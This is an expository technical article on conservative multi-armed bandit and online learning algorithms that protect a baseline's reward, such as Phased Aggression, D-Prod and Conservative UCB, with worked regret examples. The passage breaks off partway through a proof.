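# Conservative Bandits and Online Learning Under a Baseline Constraint

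## The bandit problem and the role of a baseline

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and receives its reward, without learning what the other actions would have yielded. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. The learner has to divide its rounds between exploration, trying actions to learn their rewards, and exploitation, playing the action that looks best so far. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the model to the design of medical trials that would yield useful data with little harm to patients. Later uses include web design, advertising and pricing.

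In most of these uses, an acceptable option is already in place, such as a hospital's standard treatment or a web page that earns money. Conservative bandit methods search for something better while performing nearly as well as this known action or policy, called the baseline.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) introduce the problem in *Conservative Bandits* with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have tuned the page for years, but the manager suspects that other content would earn more and wants to use a bandit algorithm to find it. However, Zonlex cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point in time. It could test alternatives on a tenth of its traffic, but if the two best pages differ only slightly, the test may take far too long, and stopping early gives up the possible gain. It could also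 run the old page until it has saved enough to cover any later loss, but it would learn nothing about the alternatives until then.

### Rewards, feedback and regret

Action 0 is the baseline, and actions 1 to K are the alternatives. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one action and receives its reward, which is between 0 and 1 in the examples below.

Theorists make one of two assumptions about how rewards are generated. Stochastic rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each action, with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know at the start. Adversarial rewards may follow any sequence, as if an opponent chose them to mislead the learner, so a guarantee has to hold for the worst sequence. The learner protects itself by randomizing its choice of action. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), for instance, lets the opponent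 see the past and the learner's current probabilities, but not the random draw that determines the action.

Feedback matters as much as the source of the rewards. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. For example, a news site learns whether a reader clicked the headline it showed, but learns nothing about the headlines it left out. Under full information, the learner sees every action's reward, like an investor who buys one stock but can check the closing prices of all of them. Slivkins notes that the learner doesn't need to explore when it has full information and the rewards are stochastic. Bandit feedback makes protecting a baseline hard because a round spent on the baseline gives the learner no information about the other actions.

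Regret is the usual measure of learning. For stochastic rewards, write m for the largest mean and r(t) for the mean reward of the action that the learner chooses in round t. Then

R(T) = T·m − [r(1) + … + r(T)].

Many papers call this quantity pseudo-regret because it leaves out the luck in individual rewards. It equals the sum, over all actions, of the gap Δ(a) = m − μ(a) times the number of plays of a. A stricter version uses the actual rewards and compares the learner with the single action that turned out best in hindsight. For example, if two pages both have a mean of 0.5, pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does, but one page will usually have collected more clicks by chance, and the stricter version counts that difference. Adversarial rewards have no fixed means, so regret must then be defined using the reward sequence.

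A learner makes progress if its regret grows more slowly than T. Good algorithms achieve regret of order √T in the worst case, or of order log T when the gaps between actions are not tiny. Baseline regret compares the learner with the baseline instead of the best action. As Hu and colleagues point out, an ordinary algorithm already keeps baseline regret to order √T because the baseline is one of the available choices, but it guarantees nothing better. It also guarantees little about when the losses occur.

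### Confidence intervals and the UCB rule

Suppose the learner has played an action n times. Its average reward is an estimate of the true mean, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, gives the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴, the true mean lies within

√(2 ln T / n)

of the average. Slivkins calls this margin the confidence radius, and the range from the average minus the radius to the average plus the radius is the confidence interval. If there are fewer actions than rounds, all the intervals hold at once, for every action and every round, with probability at least 1 − 2/T².

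The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB, plays the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. For example, suppose T = 10,000 and a website has an old page and a new one. The old page has been shown 1,000 times with an average reward of 0.50, so its interval has radius 0.14 and upper end 0.64. The new page has been shown 50 times with an average of 0.30, so its radius is 0.61 and its upper end is 0.91. UCB therefore shows the new page despite its lower average. An action's upper end can be high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it, and either is a reason to play it. If the action is poor, further plays narrow its interval until UCB stops choosing it.

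These intervals give a regret bound. As long as each interval contains its action's true mean, the upper end of the best action's interval is at least m. The action a that UCB picks has an upper end at least as high, and that upper end is at most μ(a) plus twice the radius. So Δ(a) ≤ 2√(2 ln T / n), which rearranges to n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ(a)². Each suboptimal action therefore adds regret of order (ln T)/Δ(a). Whatever the gaps, the total regret is at most of order √(KT ln T).

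The losses can still arrive all at once. Suppose Zonlex knows that its old page earns exactly 0.5 a round, and its one alternative in fact earns nothing. After n showings, the alternative's upper confidence bound is √(18.42/n), which stays above 0.5 until n reaches 74. UCB therefore shows the worthless page in each of the first 74 rounds. The total loss is 37, less than 1% of the 5,000 that the old page would earn over 10,000 rounds. But the company has no income for the first 74 rounds, and until round 740 its total income is more than 10% below what the old page would have earned. With ten worthless alternatives, it earns nothing for 740 rounds and stays more than 10% behind until round 7,400. The manager fears such early losses when she hears that standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first.

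Experiments show the same pattern. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learners that pick two items at a time and learn only which one the user prefers. In one test, an unconstrained learner had the lowest regret of the methods compared, but its running total started, on average, at 86% of the baseline's and stayed below the required share for about 190 rounds.

### Three ways to state the requirement

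Let b(t) be the baseline's expected reward in round t, and r(t) the learner's, as before. If the baseline is a single action with a fixed mean, b(t) is the same in every round.

The total-shortfall constraint puts a fixed limit C on baseline regret, however long learning lasts:

[b(1) + … + b(T)] − [r(1) + … + r(T)] ≤ C.

Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, studied this kind of double target under full information, measuring regret both to the best expert and to the average of all experts or another fixed mixture. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, extended it to bandit feedback, with constant expected regret to one given strategy and regret of about √T to the best. Some results allow slightly more than constant regret to the given strategy, and Hu and colleagues let it grow with log T.

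The fraction constraint is the one that Zonlex needs. At every round t,

r(1) + … + r(t) ≥ (1 − α)·[b(1) + … + b(t)],

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. Wu and colleagues stated it for a single baseline action, and Kazerouni and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, for a baseline policy whose action changes from round to round. The left side minus the right side is the budget, and the constraint holds as long as the budget never falls below zero. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, plays the UCB choice only when a cautious estimate of the budget permits it.

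The per-round constraint looks at one choice at a time:

r(t) ≥ (1 − α)·b(t) in every round t.

The per-round constraint first appeared in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) as a fixed threshold on each round's expected reward. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses the fraction above and gives a clinical trial as an example. Good results for earlier patients don't help a patient who receives a bad treatment today, so each treatment must be expected to do nearly as well as the standard one. This form is still in use, for example in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026).

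Suppose the baseline earns an average reward of 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, so the fraction constraint requires an average of at least 0.45. Each baseline round then adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an action that yields no reward removes 0.45, so nine baseline rounds are needed to offset it. A cautious learner needs this much budget before first trying any alternative, even one that later proves excellent, because it has to allow for a mean of zero. An action with a mean of 0.4 removes only 0.05 on average, which one baseline round offsets, while an action with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15, three times what the baseline adds.

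| Constraint | Shortfall allowed by round 10 | By round 100 | By round 10,000 | Trial of an action that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall, with C = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Allowed from the first round; ten trials use up the limit |
| Fraction, with α = 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 | Allowed after nine baseline rounds |
| Per-round, with α = 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 | Never allowed |

Over 10,000 rounds, the fraction constraint allows a hundred times as much loss as a total limit of 5, but in the first hundred rounds it is tighter. A company with some savings and a long horizon might well prefer the fixed limit, but one that depends on each week's income could not.

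Any learner that meets the per-round constraint also meets the fraction constraint, because summing the first over all rounds gives the second. A learner can meet the fraction constraint without meeting the per-round one, by earning more than required in early rounds and less in later ones. However, the per-round constraint does not keep the total loss small. A learner that played an action with a mean of 0.45 for all 10,000 rounds would satisfy it and finish 500 behind the baseline. The constraint rules out even a single bad round, so the learner cannot try any action whose mean might be below 0.45. The per-round papers named above all assume that rewards are a linear function of an action's known features, so data from safe actions also help the learner estimate the rewards of actions it has not yet tried.

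### When the constraint must hold, and how surely

The same constraint formula can be much stricter or looser depending, in part, on when it must hold. In the example with a single worthless page, UCB finishes 37 behind after 10,000 rounds, when the fraction constraint would allow 500. It easily meets the constraint at the final round but violates it in each of the first 739 rounds. Wu and colleagues reject an earlier algorithm, Tor Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, because it explores too much at the beginning, even though it can meet the requirement at the end. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) considers an intermediate case in which a manager checks the total at set times, such as every few days. With a check every 1,000 rounds, UCB would also pass in the worthless-page example.

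Constraints also differ in whether they apply to mean rewards or to the rewards actually received. Suppose that each visitor clicks the old page with probability one half, and that the constraint requires a total reward of at least 0.45 after the first visitor. Half the time that visitor does not click, so the learner violates the constraint even though it played the baseline. Wu and colleagues therefore use means in the stochastic setting, so that playing the baseline is always safe. *SHPRR* (2026), which studies the search for the best action, uses received rewards and sets a budget for their cumulative shortfall against the baseline's mean, which must hold at every pull. Its learner cannot play the baseline, so it has no safe action to fall back on.

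Even when the constraint is on mean rewards, the learner's choices depend on noisy data, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Under a high-probability guarantee, the constraint holds in every round of a run with probability at least 1 − δ. This is stronger than a separate guarantee for each round. If each round may fail with probability 1%, different runs can fail at different times, so the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds may be far above 1%.

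A guarantee in expectation averages over all possible runs, so it can hold even when some runs are disastrous. For example, a learner that earns nothing forever with probability 0.1, and otherwise matches the baseline, satisfies the fraction constraint with α = 0.1 in expectation at every round. A high-probability guarantee can be converted into one in expectation. Since rewards are never negative, if the constraint holds with share α′ with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total is at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) times the baseline's. Wu and colleagues set δ = 1/T and α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ), which makes that product exactly 1 − α. The order of the regret does not change as long as α exceeds 1/T by a constant factor.

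The two forms tend to go with different constraints. Wu and colleagues prove that the fraction constraint holds with high probability in all rounds simultaneously, while Müller and colleagues bound the expected shortfall over a known number of rounds. Hu and colleagues also protect the baseline in expectation, for every horizon fixed in advance. A guarantee in expectation is weaker for a company that will run its learner only once, even where the permitted shortfall is much smaller.

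## Limiting the total shortfall against the baseline

The total-shortfall constraint is the oldest of the three. In its strongest form, baseline regret must stay below a constant while regret against the best action grows more slowly than T. The learner can meet the first requirement by always playing the baseline, or the second by running an ordinary algorithm, but meeting both at once is harder.

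The results below assume full information and possibly adversarial rewards between 0 and 1. The learner picks among K actions. The baseline is either a single action or a fixed mixture of actions, such as a fund that holds every stock in equal shares.

### Giving the baseline a head start

Hedge, the standard algorithm for this setting, keeps a weight for each of the K actions and multiplies it after every round by e^(η × the action's reward). It picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. With η of order √(ln K / T), the regret against the best action over T rounds is at most of order √(T ln K).

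One way to favour the baseline is to give it more starting weight than the other actions. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) analyses unequal starting weights for an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's past record and plays whichever action then leads. An action with starting weight w also receives a penalty proportional to ln(1/w), so an action with a small weight needs a better record to lead. The basic version has regret of at most √T·(ln(1/w) + 2) to an action with weight w. A second version groups actions with similar penalties, runs one copy of the algorithm within each group, and uses another copy to choose among the groups. Its regret to each action is of order √(T ln(1/w)). Lowering an action's weight from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the leading term of this bound by a factor of only √3, or about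 1.7.

Both bounds on baseline regret stay of order √T even when the baseline's starting weight w is close to 1. The term ln(1/w) is then close to 0, but the 2 in the first bound remains, so for T = 10,000 that bound is still 200.

Even-Dar and colleagues show that the fault lies in the algorithms, not just in the proofs. Suppose two stocks take turns, the first paying 1 in odd rounds and the second paying 1 in even rounds. Over T rounds, each earns T/2, and so does any fixed mixture of them. Hedge starts with equal weights. After the first stock pays, Hedge shifts about c/√T of its probability towards that stock, where c is a constant, just before the second stock pays. The second stock's payment then reverses the shift. Hedge therefore falls about c/√T further behind the baseline in each pair of rounds, or about (c/2)√T over all T/2 pairs. With T = 10,000 and c = 1, it finishes about 50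 behind a fixed baseline.

The same weakness affects every rule whose probabilities depend only on the difference between the two actions' total rewards, including Hedge with any starting weights. Suppose the action with the lower starting probability gets a reward of 1 in every round while the other gets 0, and let n be the number of rounds before the first action's probability reaches 2/3. The learner loses at least 1/3 in each of those rounds, so its regret is at least n/3. The probability rose from at most 1/2 to 2/3, so at least one round raised it by 1/(6n) or more. An opponent can repeat the opening rounds up to that one, then alternate the reward between the two actions, and finally reverse the opening rounds so that both actions total T/2. The learner loses at least 1/(6n) on each alternating pair of rounds, or about T/(12n) in all if n is much smaller than T.

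The product of the two regrets is therefore at least of order T. A rule of this kind can keep its baseline regret constant only if its regret to the best action is of order T, which means it has hardly learned. Changing the learning rate only trades one regret for the other. For any a between 0 and 1/2, Even-Dar and colleagues can tune Hedge to have regret of order T^(1/2 − a) to the average of all actions, but its regret to the best action rises to order T^(1/2 + a), apart from a factor that depends on K.

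### Phased Aggression

Even-Dar and colleagues get around this limit by letting the learner take risks only after it has built a lead large enough to cover the possible losses. In the simplest case, the goal is never to fall behind the worst action. The learner weights the K actions equally until the best is K·R ahead of the worst, where R is the regret bound of an ordinary algorithm. The equal mixture is then at least R ahead of the worst action, so the learner can switch to the ordinary algorithm and lose up to R without falling behind.

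Phased Aggression limits the total shortfall against any chosen baseline and moves away from that baseline in small steps. It needs a learning algorithm, such as Hedge, whose regret stays below R throughout T rounds.

1. In the first phase, the learner follows the learning algorithm with probability 1/R and the baseline otherwise.
2. After each round, it computes how far the best action is ahead of the baseline, counting only rewards since the phase began.
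3. When that lead reaches 2R, the phase ends. The learner doubles the learning algorithm's probability and restarts that algorithm from its initial state.
4. After about log₂ R phases the probability reaches 1, and the learner follows the learning algorithm alone until round T.

Consider a phase in which the learning algorithm has probability w. The algorithm can fall at most R behind the baseline, and the learner incurs only a share w of that loss, so the learner loses at most wR in the phase. If the phase ends, the best action is at least 2R ahead of the baseline. The learning algorithm is within R of the best action, so it is at least R ahead of the baseline, and the learner has gained at least wR. In phase k, wR = 2^(k−1). The learner has therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−2) = 2^(k−1) − 1 over the completed phases before phase k, and it can lose at most 2^(k−1) in phase k,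 so it is never more than 1 behind the baseline.

For example, with two actions and T = 10,000, Hedge's regret is at most 59, which we can round up to R = 64.

| Phase | Probability of following Hedge | Gain already secured | Largest possible loss in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/32 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 31 | 32 |
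| Last | 1 | 63 | 64 |

The restarts are essential to the proof because Hedge's regret bound applies only to regret measured from its first round. If Hedge carried its weights over from an earlier phase, it might start the new phase with most of its weight on one stock and fall more than R behind the baseline before it recovered.

The learner's regret against the best action is at most 2R in each phase, so the total is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1). With Hedge as the subroutine, this bound is of order √(T ln K)·(log T + log log K). In the example, the bound is 896, about fifteen times the bound for Hedge alone.

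The method can also be slow to take advantage of a better option. Suppose the baseline pays 0.5 in every round and the only alternative pays 0.6. The alternative's lead grows by 0.1 a round, so each phase lasts 1,280 rounds, and the learner doesn't follow Hedge fully until round 7,680. If the alternative pays 0.51, its lead after 10,000 rounds is 100, which is too small to end the first phase, so the learner follows Hedge one time in 64 throughout.

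The guarantee holds with certainty for an investor who splits money in these proportions, but only in expectation for a learner that has to pick a single action at random. It also depends on full information. With bandit feedback and a single-action baseline, constant regret to the baseline rules out sublinear regret to all the other actions, a result Müller and colleagues attribute to Lattimore (2015).

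A learner also cannot always keep its total shortfall small against two baselines at once. If there are two actions and each is a baseline, doing so requires low regret against the better action, and no algorithm can keep that regret below order √T in the worst case.

### Protection without phases

Even-Dar and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no restarts. D-Prod, which builds on a suggestion by Tong Zhang, treats the baseline as an extra action with starting weight 1 − η and divides the remaining η equally among the others. After each round it updates every weight by

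w(a) ← w(a)·[1 + η·(reward of a − reward of the baseline)].

The baseline's own weight never changes. Because the learner picks actions in proportion to their weights, the sum of all weights grows each round by the factor 1 + η·(learner's reward − baseline's reward). The sum starts at 1 and can never fall below 1 − η, the baseline's share. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 + x) ≤ x, gives

baseline regret ≤ −ln(1 − η)/η,

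which is below 1.4 for every η up to 1/2. With η = √(ln K / T), the regret to the best action is of order √(T ln K) + √(T/ln K)·ln T. When the two stocks take turns and the baseline is their average, D-Prod finishes less than 0.1 behind after 10,000 rounds. The stocks together hold a share of only about η, so small shifts between them cost very little.

Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, apply the same kind of update to just two options, a learning algorithm A and a benchmark B. Their algorithm is called (A,B)-Prod. B keeps the weight 1 − η, and A starts at η and changes by

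w(A) ← w(A)·[1 + η·(reward of A − reward of B)].

In each round the learner follows A with probability w(A)/(w(A) + 1 − η). Its regret to B is again below 1.4, and its total reward falls short of A's by at most ln(1/η)/η + ηT. The first term comes from starting A with so little weight, and the second allows for fluctuations between A and B. With η = ½√(ln T / T), the sum is below 2√(T ln T) for T ≥ 10. The proof doesn't require B to be fixed, so B can itself be a learning algorithm.

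For T = 10,000, the sum is about 430. If A is Hedge on two actions, the total regret to the best action is therefore at most about 490, a little over half the bound for Phased Aggression.

### The smallest possible price

All these methods have regret to the best action that grows somewhat faster than √T. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable. Any algorithm with regret of order √T to the best action must, on some sequence, also have regret of order √T to the average of all actions, even if there are only two. In their proof, an opponent chooses the rewards in response to the algorithm's probabilities. The opponent rewards the other action when the algorithm shifts probability quickly towards the leader, and keeps rewarding the leader when the algorithm shifts slowly.

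The constant in this lower bound is extremely small. For an algorithm whose regret to the best action is at most √T, the proof guarantees only that the regret to the average is at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶·√T, which stays below 1 until T exceeds 10³⁰. The theorem therefore establishes how the two regrets grow, but its bound is almost uninformative for runs of realistic length.

The second part of the theorem is that any algorithm whose regret to the best action is at most √(T log T)/10 must have regret of at least order T^0.02 to the average. Even-Dar and colleagues left open whether a similar bound holds for every algorithm with regret of order √(T log T) to the best action. Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010) showed in *Prediction strategies without loss* that it does not. For any Z below 1/e, their algorithm has baseline regret of at most order Z√T and regret to the best action of at most order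 √(T ln(K/Z)), and no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Setting Z = 1/√T gives constant baseline regret. If Z decreases faster than 1/√T, the bound on baseline regret shrinks as T grows.

Kapralov and Panigrahy's method compares two actions using a running difference in rewards that gives less weight to older rounds. A curve converts this difference into probabilities, which change slowly when the actions are close and quickly when one is far ahead. For more than two actions, the algorithm starts with the baseline and improves it with one action after another. They prove that discounting old rounds is necessary, because a rule that uses only undiscounted totals cannot keep the shortfall small. Even-Dar and colleagues had found the same problem with Hedge.

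Their regret bound grows at the optimal rate, but its constants are large. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, T = 10,000 and a permitted shortfall of 1, the bound is about 1,500. Phased Aggression and (A,B)-Prod both have smaller bounds at that horizon.

For two actions it is possible to calculate the trade-off exactly, as Koolen did in *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (2013). Suppose one action is the baseline and exactly one of the two pays 1 in each round. If a fair coin decides which, every learner earns T/2 on average, whatever it does. Now suppose that a learner promises regret of at most r₀ to the baseline and r₁ to the alternative on every sequence. On each sequence it must then earn at least the larger of the two promised totals, so the average of that larger total over all coin sequences cannot exceed T/2. This condition rearranges to

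r₀ ≥ E[max(0, S − (r₁ − r₀))],

where S is the alternative's lead over the baseline after T coin flips and E is the average over all sequences. A learner can achieve every pair of nonnegative promises that meets the condition. For T = 10,000, a normal approximation to S gives the following pairs.

| Regret to the baseline | Regret to the alternative |
|---|---|
| 39.9 | 39.9 |
| 8.3 | 108 |
| 0.85 | 201 |
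| 0.04 | 300 |

Protection adds fairly little regret compared with the largest total that an action could earn. Lowering the baseline regret from about 40 to below 1 raises the other regret from 40 to 201, which is 2% of that total. With only one alternative, (A,B)-Prod can use that action as A, and its bound of about 430 is then a little more than twice the optimum for the same protection.

### Learning without a known horizon

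The algorithms above use the horizon T to set their parameters. If T is unknown, Phased Aggression can be run with a guessed horizon, then restarted with double the guess each time the horizon runs out. Each run adds at most 1 to the baseline regret, so the total is at most of order log T. Starting from a guess of one round, covering 10,000 rounds takes 14 runs.

This remedy does not fix a second weakness, which is that Phased Aggression sets R for the worst case even when the problem is easier. When rewards are stochastic and one action is clearly better than the rest, Hedge can have regret of order (ln K)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best means. That bound does not grow with T, but Phased Aggression still needs a lead of about 2√T before it first gives the learner more weight.

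Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, address both problems with an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge. It mixes Hedge with the baseline as before, but replaces the fixed R with an estimate that starts at 2 and grows only when Hedge's observed regret requires it. After each round the algorithm runs two tests:

- If Hedge's regret since its last restart exceeds the estimate, the algorithm doubles the estimate, as many times as necessary, and begins a new stage. Hedge restarts with a small probability.
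- Otherwise, if the best action's lead over the baseline exceeds twice the estimate, the algorithm begins a new phase within the same stage. Hedge restarts with about twice its previous probability.

On easy data Hedge's regret stays small, which keeps the estimate small, so the learner needs only a modest lead to move away from the baseline. On hard data the estimate rises towards √T, and the algorithm becomes as cautious as Phased Aggression.

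Hu and colleagues prove three bounds that hold without knowledge of T, of Δ or of how the rewards arise. Baseline regret is of order log² T in every environment. Regret to the best action is of order √(T ln K)·log² T for adversarial rewards and (ln K)·log² T/Δ for stochastic rewards with a single best action. The logarithm in the baseline bound is squared because small deficits add up. A completed phase may earn up to 2 less than it could have lost, so a stage with order log T phases can end with a deficit of order log T, and up to order log T stages can bring the total to order log² T.

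The paper's summary describes the baseline regret as constant "up to logarithmic factors", but these factors matter at ordinary horizons. For T = 10,000, (ln T)² is 85 and √T is 100, so the bound is little better than plain Hedge's unless its hidden constants are small. For T = 1,000,000, the values are 191 and 1,000. Restarting Phased Aggression with doubled horizons gives a smaller baseline bound, of order log T, so the main advance in COMPASS-Hedge is its faster learning on stochastic rewards. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the extra logarithms are necessary or result from the restarts.

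The adversarial bound also assumes a limit on how strongly the opponent can react to the learner. The expected rewards in the next round may differ only slightly between any two possible histories, and these differences may add up to at most order √n over any n rounds. The opponent may remember the whole history but may not drastically change the rewards in response to one earlier choice. The baseline bound does not require this condition.

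Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. They measured its regret against NVIDIA, the best stock in hindsight, and against SPY, a fund that tracks the index. COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to both, while Hedge and a horizon-free version of it fell well behind both. In a second test, a game against an adversarial opponent, COMPASS-Hedge's average regret fell towards zero whether the baseline was good or poor. The stock data contain abrupt market changes, so they don't satisfy the assumptions of the stochastic bound. Neither version of Hedge protects a baseline, so the market test is evidence that protection is useful, but not that COMPASS-Hedge does better than Phased Aggression or (A,B)-Prod.

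## Keeping a fixed fraction of the baseline's reward at all times

The algorithms in the previous section use full information to limit the total shortfall. A bandit learner has to give up reward to learn about other actions, and a fixed limit allows too little of this exploration. The fraction constraint allows a shortfall that grows with every round. Wu and colleagues analyse two algorithms for this constraint, BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB, and show that Conservative UCB loses far less reward in satisfying it.

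### The model and the case for it

In the basic version, the learner knows the baseline's mean reward, μ₀, which is reasonable for a web page or a treatment with a long record. The K alternatives have unknown means between 0 and 1. Each reward is the action's mean plus independent 1-subgaussian noise, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance 1. As before, m is the largest mean, and Δ₀ = m − μ₀ is the baseline's gap.

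The budget is the learner's total reward beyond what the constraint requires. It grows by αμ₀ in each round the learner plays the baseline, and changes by μ(a) − (1 − α)μ₀ when the learner plays action a.

The permitted shortfall, αμ₀t, grows in proportion to t, while the regret of UCB grows roughly as √(Kt). Most of the examples below use T = 10,000, K = 4, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. With these values, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the allowance of 0.05t overtakes UCB's possible loss of √(4t) at round 1,600. From then on, UCB could run without restriction and still satisfy the constraint. Learning and safety therefore conflict only early in the run, so a good algorithm should give up reward for safety only during that period.

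Checking the constraint in every round matters most early on, when Zonlex could run out of cash. A referee of the paper by Wu and colleagues added that bad service to the first customers could also ruin a company. The same concern arises with dialogue systems, educational games and factory processes, where designers hesitate to depart far from established practice. The extra checks do not change the worst-case order of regret, because Wu and colleagues' lower bound uses only the constraint at the final round.

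### BudgetFirst

BudgetFirst is a version of the Zonlex manager's plan to save up before experimenting. It plays the baseline for t₀ rounds and then runs UCB for the remaining rounds. Let R be a bound on UCB's regret over all T rounds that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R is of order √(KT·ln(ln T/δ)).

UCB's shortfall against the baseline can't exceed its regret to the best action, so after t rounds the learner has earned at least tμ₀ − R. The constraint demands (1 − α)μ₀t. The learner is therefore safe once αμ₀t ≥ R, which gives

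t₀ = R/(αμ₀).

Each baseline round adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the total regret can reach R + RΔ₀/(αμ₀). If Δ₀ is not small, this is of order R/(αμ₀), so the constraint multiplies UCB's regret by about 1/(αμ₀). In the running example, √(KT) is 200 and 1/(αμ₀) is 20, so BudgetFirst plays the baseline for 4,000 rounds, although the budget would cover a first trial after nine rounds.

The reserve is larger than it needs to be. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that BudgetFirst saves enough to cover UCB's regret over the whole run, when UCB itself starts to rebuild the budget long before the end. Suppose UCB's regret after s rounds is at most C√s, where C is of order √K apart from logarithms. In those s rounds it earns at least ms − C√s, and the constraint demands (1 − α)μ₀s. The budget therefore falls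 by at most

C√s − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)s.

This expression rises to a peak of C²/[4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)] and then declines, because the regret grows more slowly than the surplus that a good action earns. The baseline only has to cover the peak. With C = 2 and a best action that earns 0.6, so that Δ₀ = 0.1, the peak is 6.7, which 133 baseline rounds are enough to cover.

Calculating this figure requires Δ₀, which is rarely known. Setting Δ₀ to zero in the formula is safe but raises the reserve to 400 rounds. Neither figure depends on T, so the multiplicative penalty comes from the size of BudgetFirst's reserve rather than the algorithm's two-stage design. The reserve for an unknown gap does grow with 1/(αμ₀)², so halving α to 0.05 raises it from 400 rounds to 1,600.

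### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB starts exploring as soon as the budget can cover one trial, and it returns to the baseline whenever the budget runs low. It needs neither T nor Δ₀. In round t it takes the following steps:

1. For each alternative a, it computes the average reward over the n(a) plays so far and a confidence radius √(ψ(n(a))/n(a)), where ψ(n) = 2 ln(Kn³/δ). These give the upper bound and the lower bound λ(a), which the algorithm replaces with 0 if it is negative. An untried action has a lower bound of 0. For the baseline, both bounds equal μ₀.
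2. It finds UCB's choice J, the action with the highest upper bound.
3. It computes a lower bound ξ on the budget that would result from playing J. It adds up the lower bounds of all the actions played so far, adds λ(J), and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If ξ ≥ 0, it plays J. Otherwise it plays the baseline, and the round is a conservative round.

The sum in step 3 uses the current lower bounds for all past plays. If the learner has tried an action 200 times, all 200 plays count at the current λ(a), including those made when the learner had almost no data on the action. Its estimate of the budget from earlier rounds can therefore rise as it gathers more data.

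With ψ as defined above, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every confidence interval contains its true mean in every round. When they all do, ξ never exceeds the true budget, so every play that passes the test keeps the budget at zero or more, and baseline rounds only add to it. The constraint therefore holds in every round.

J can be the baseline itself, but only when the upper bound of every alternative has fallen to μ₀ or below. If the intervals are correct, no alternative is better than the baseline, and the algorithm plays the baseline from then on without regret.

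The first trial comes at about round 1/α, which is round 10 in the running example.

### The regret bound and its proof

Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues covers safety and regret together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round and, for every horizon T, the regret is at most the sum of three terms:

- Σ [4L/Δ(a) + Δ(a)], over the alternatives with Δ(a) > 0
- 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀)
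- (6L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max{Δ(a), Δ₀ − Δ(a)}, over all K alternatives

Here L = ψ(T), which grows only with the logarithm of T. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The other two bound the regret from conservative rounds. In the worst case over all possible means, the theorem gives

R(T) of order √(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The constraint therefore adds to UCB's regret instead of multiplying it.

The proof assumes that all the intervals are correct. The first term follows from the earlier argument for UCB, which here limits the plays of a suboptimal alternative to n(a) ≤ 4L/Δ(a)² + 1. The new step is to bound the number of conservative rounds by looking at the last one.

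Call that round τ. Before it, the learner has played the baseline N₀ times and each alternative n(a) times, so τ = N₀ + Σn(a) + 1. The learner played the baseline in round τ because the test failed, which means that

N₀μ₀ + Σ n(a)λ(a) + λ(J) < (1 − α)μ₀τ.

Dropping λ(J), which is never negative, and collecting the baseline terms on the left gives

αμ₀N₀ < (1 − α)μ₀ + Σ n(a)·[(1 − α)μ₀ − λ(a)].

The left side is the budget that the baseline rounds have built up. The right side is the most that the alternatives could have used, by the learner's cautious estimate, plus what one more trial would use. If the right side is small, the learner can't have played the baseline often.

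Since the true mean lies at most one radius above the average, and the average at most one radius above the lower bound, λ(a) ≥ μ(a) − 2√(L/n(a)). The amount charged to action a is therefore at most

S(a) = n(a)·[(1 − α)μ₀ − μ(a)] + 2√(L·n(a)).

There are two cases.

If μ(a) is below (1 − α)μ₀, every play reduces the budget, but UCB plays the action at most 4L/Δ(a)² + 1 times. Substituting this limit gives S(a) ≤ 8L/Δ(a) + 2.

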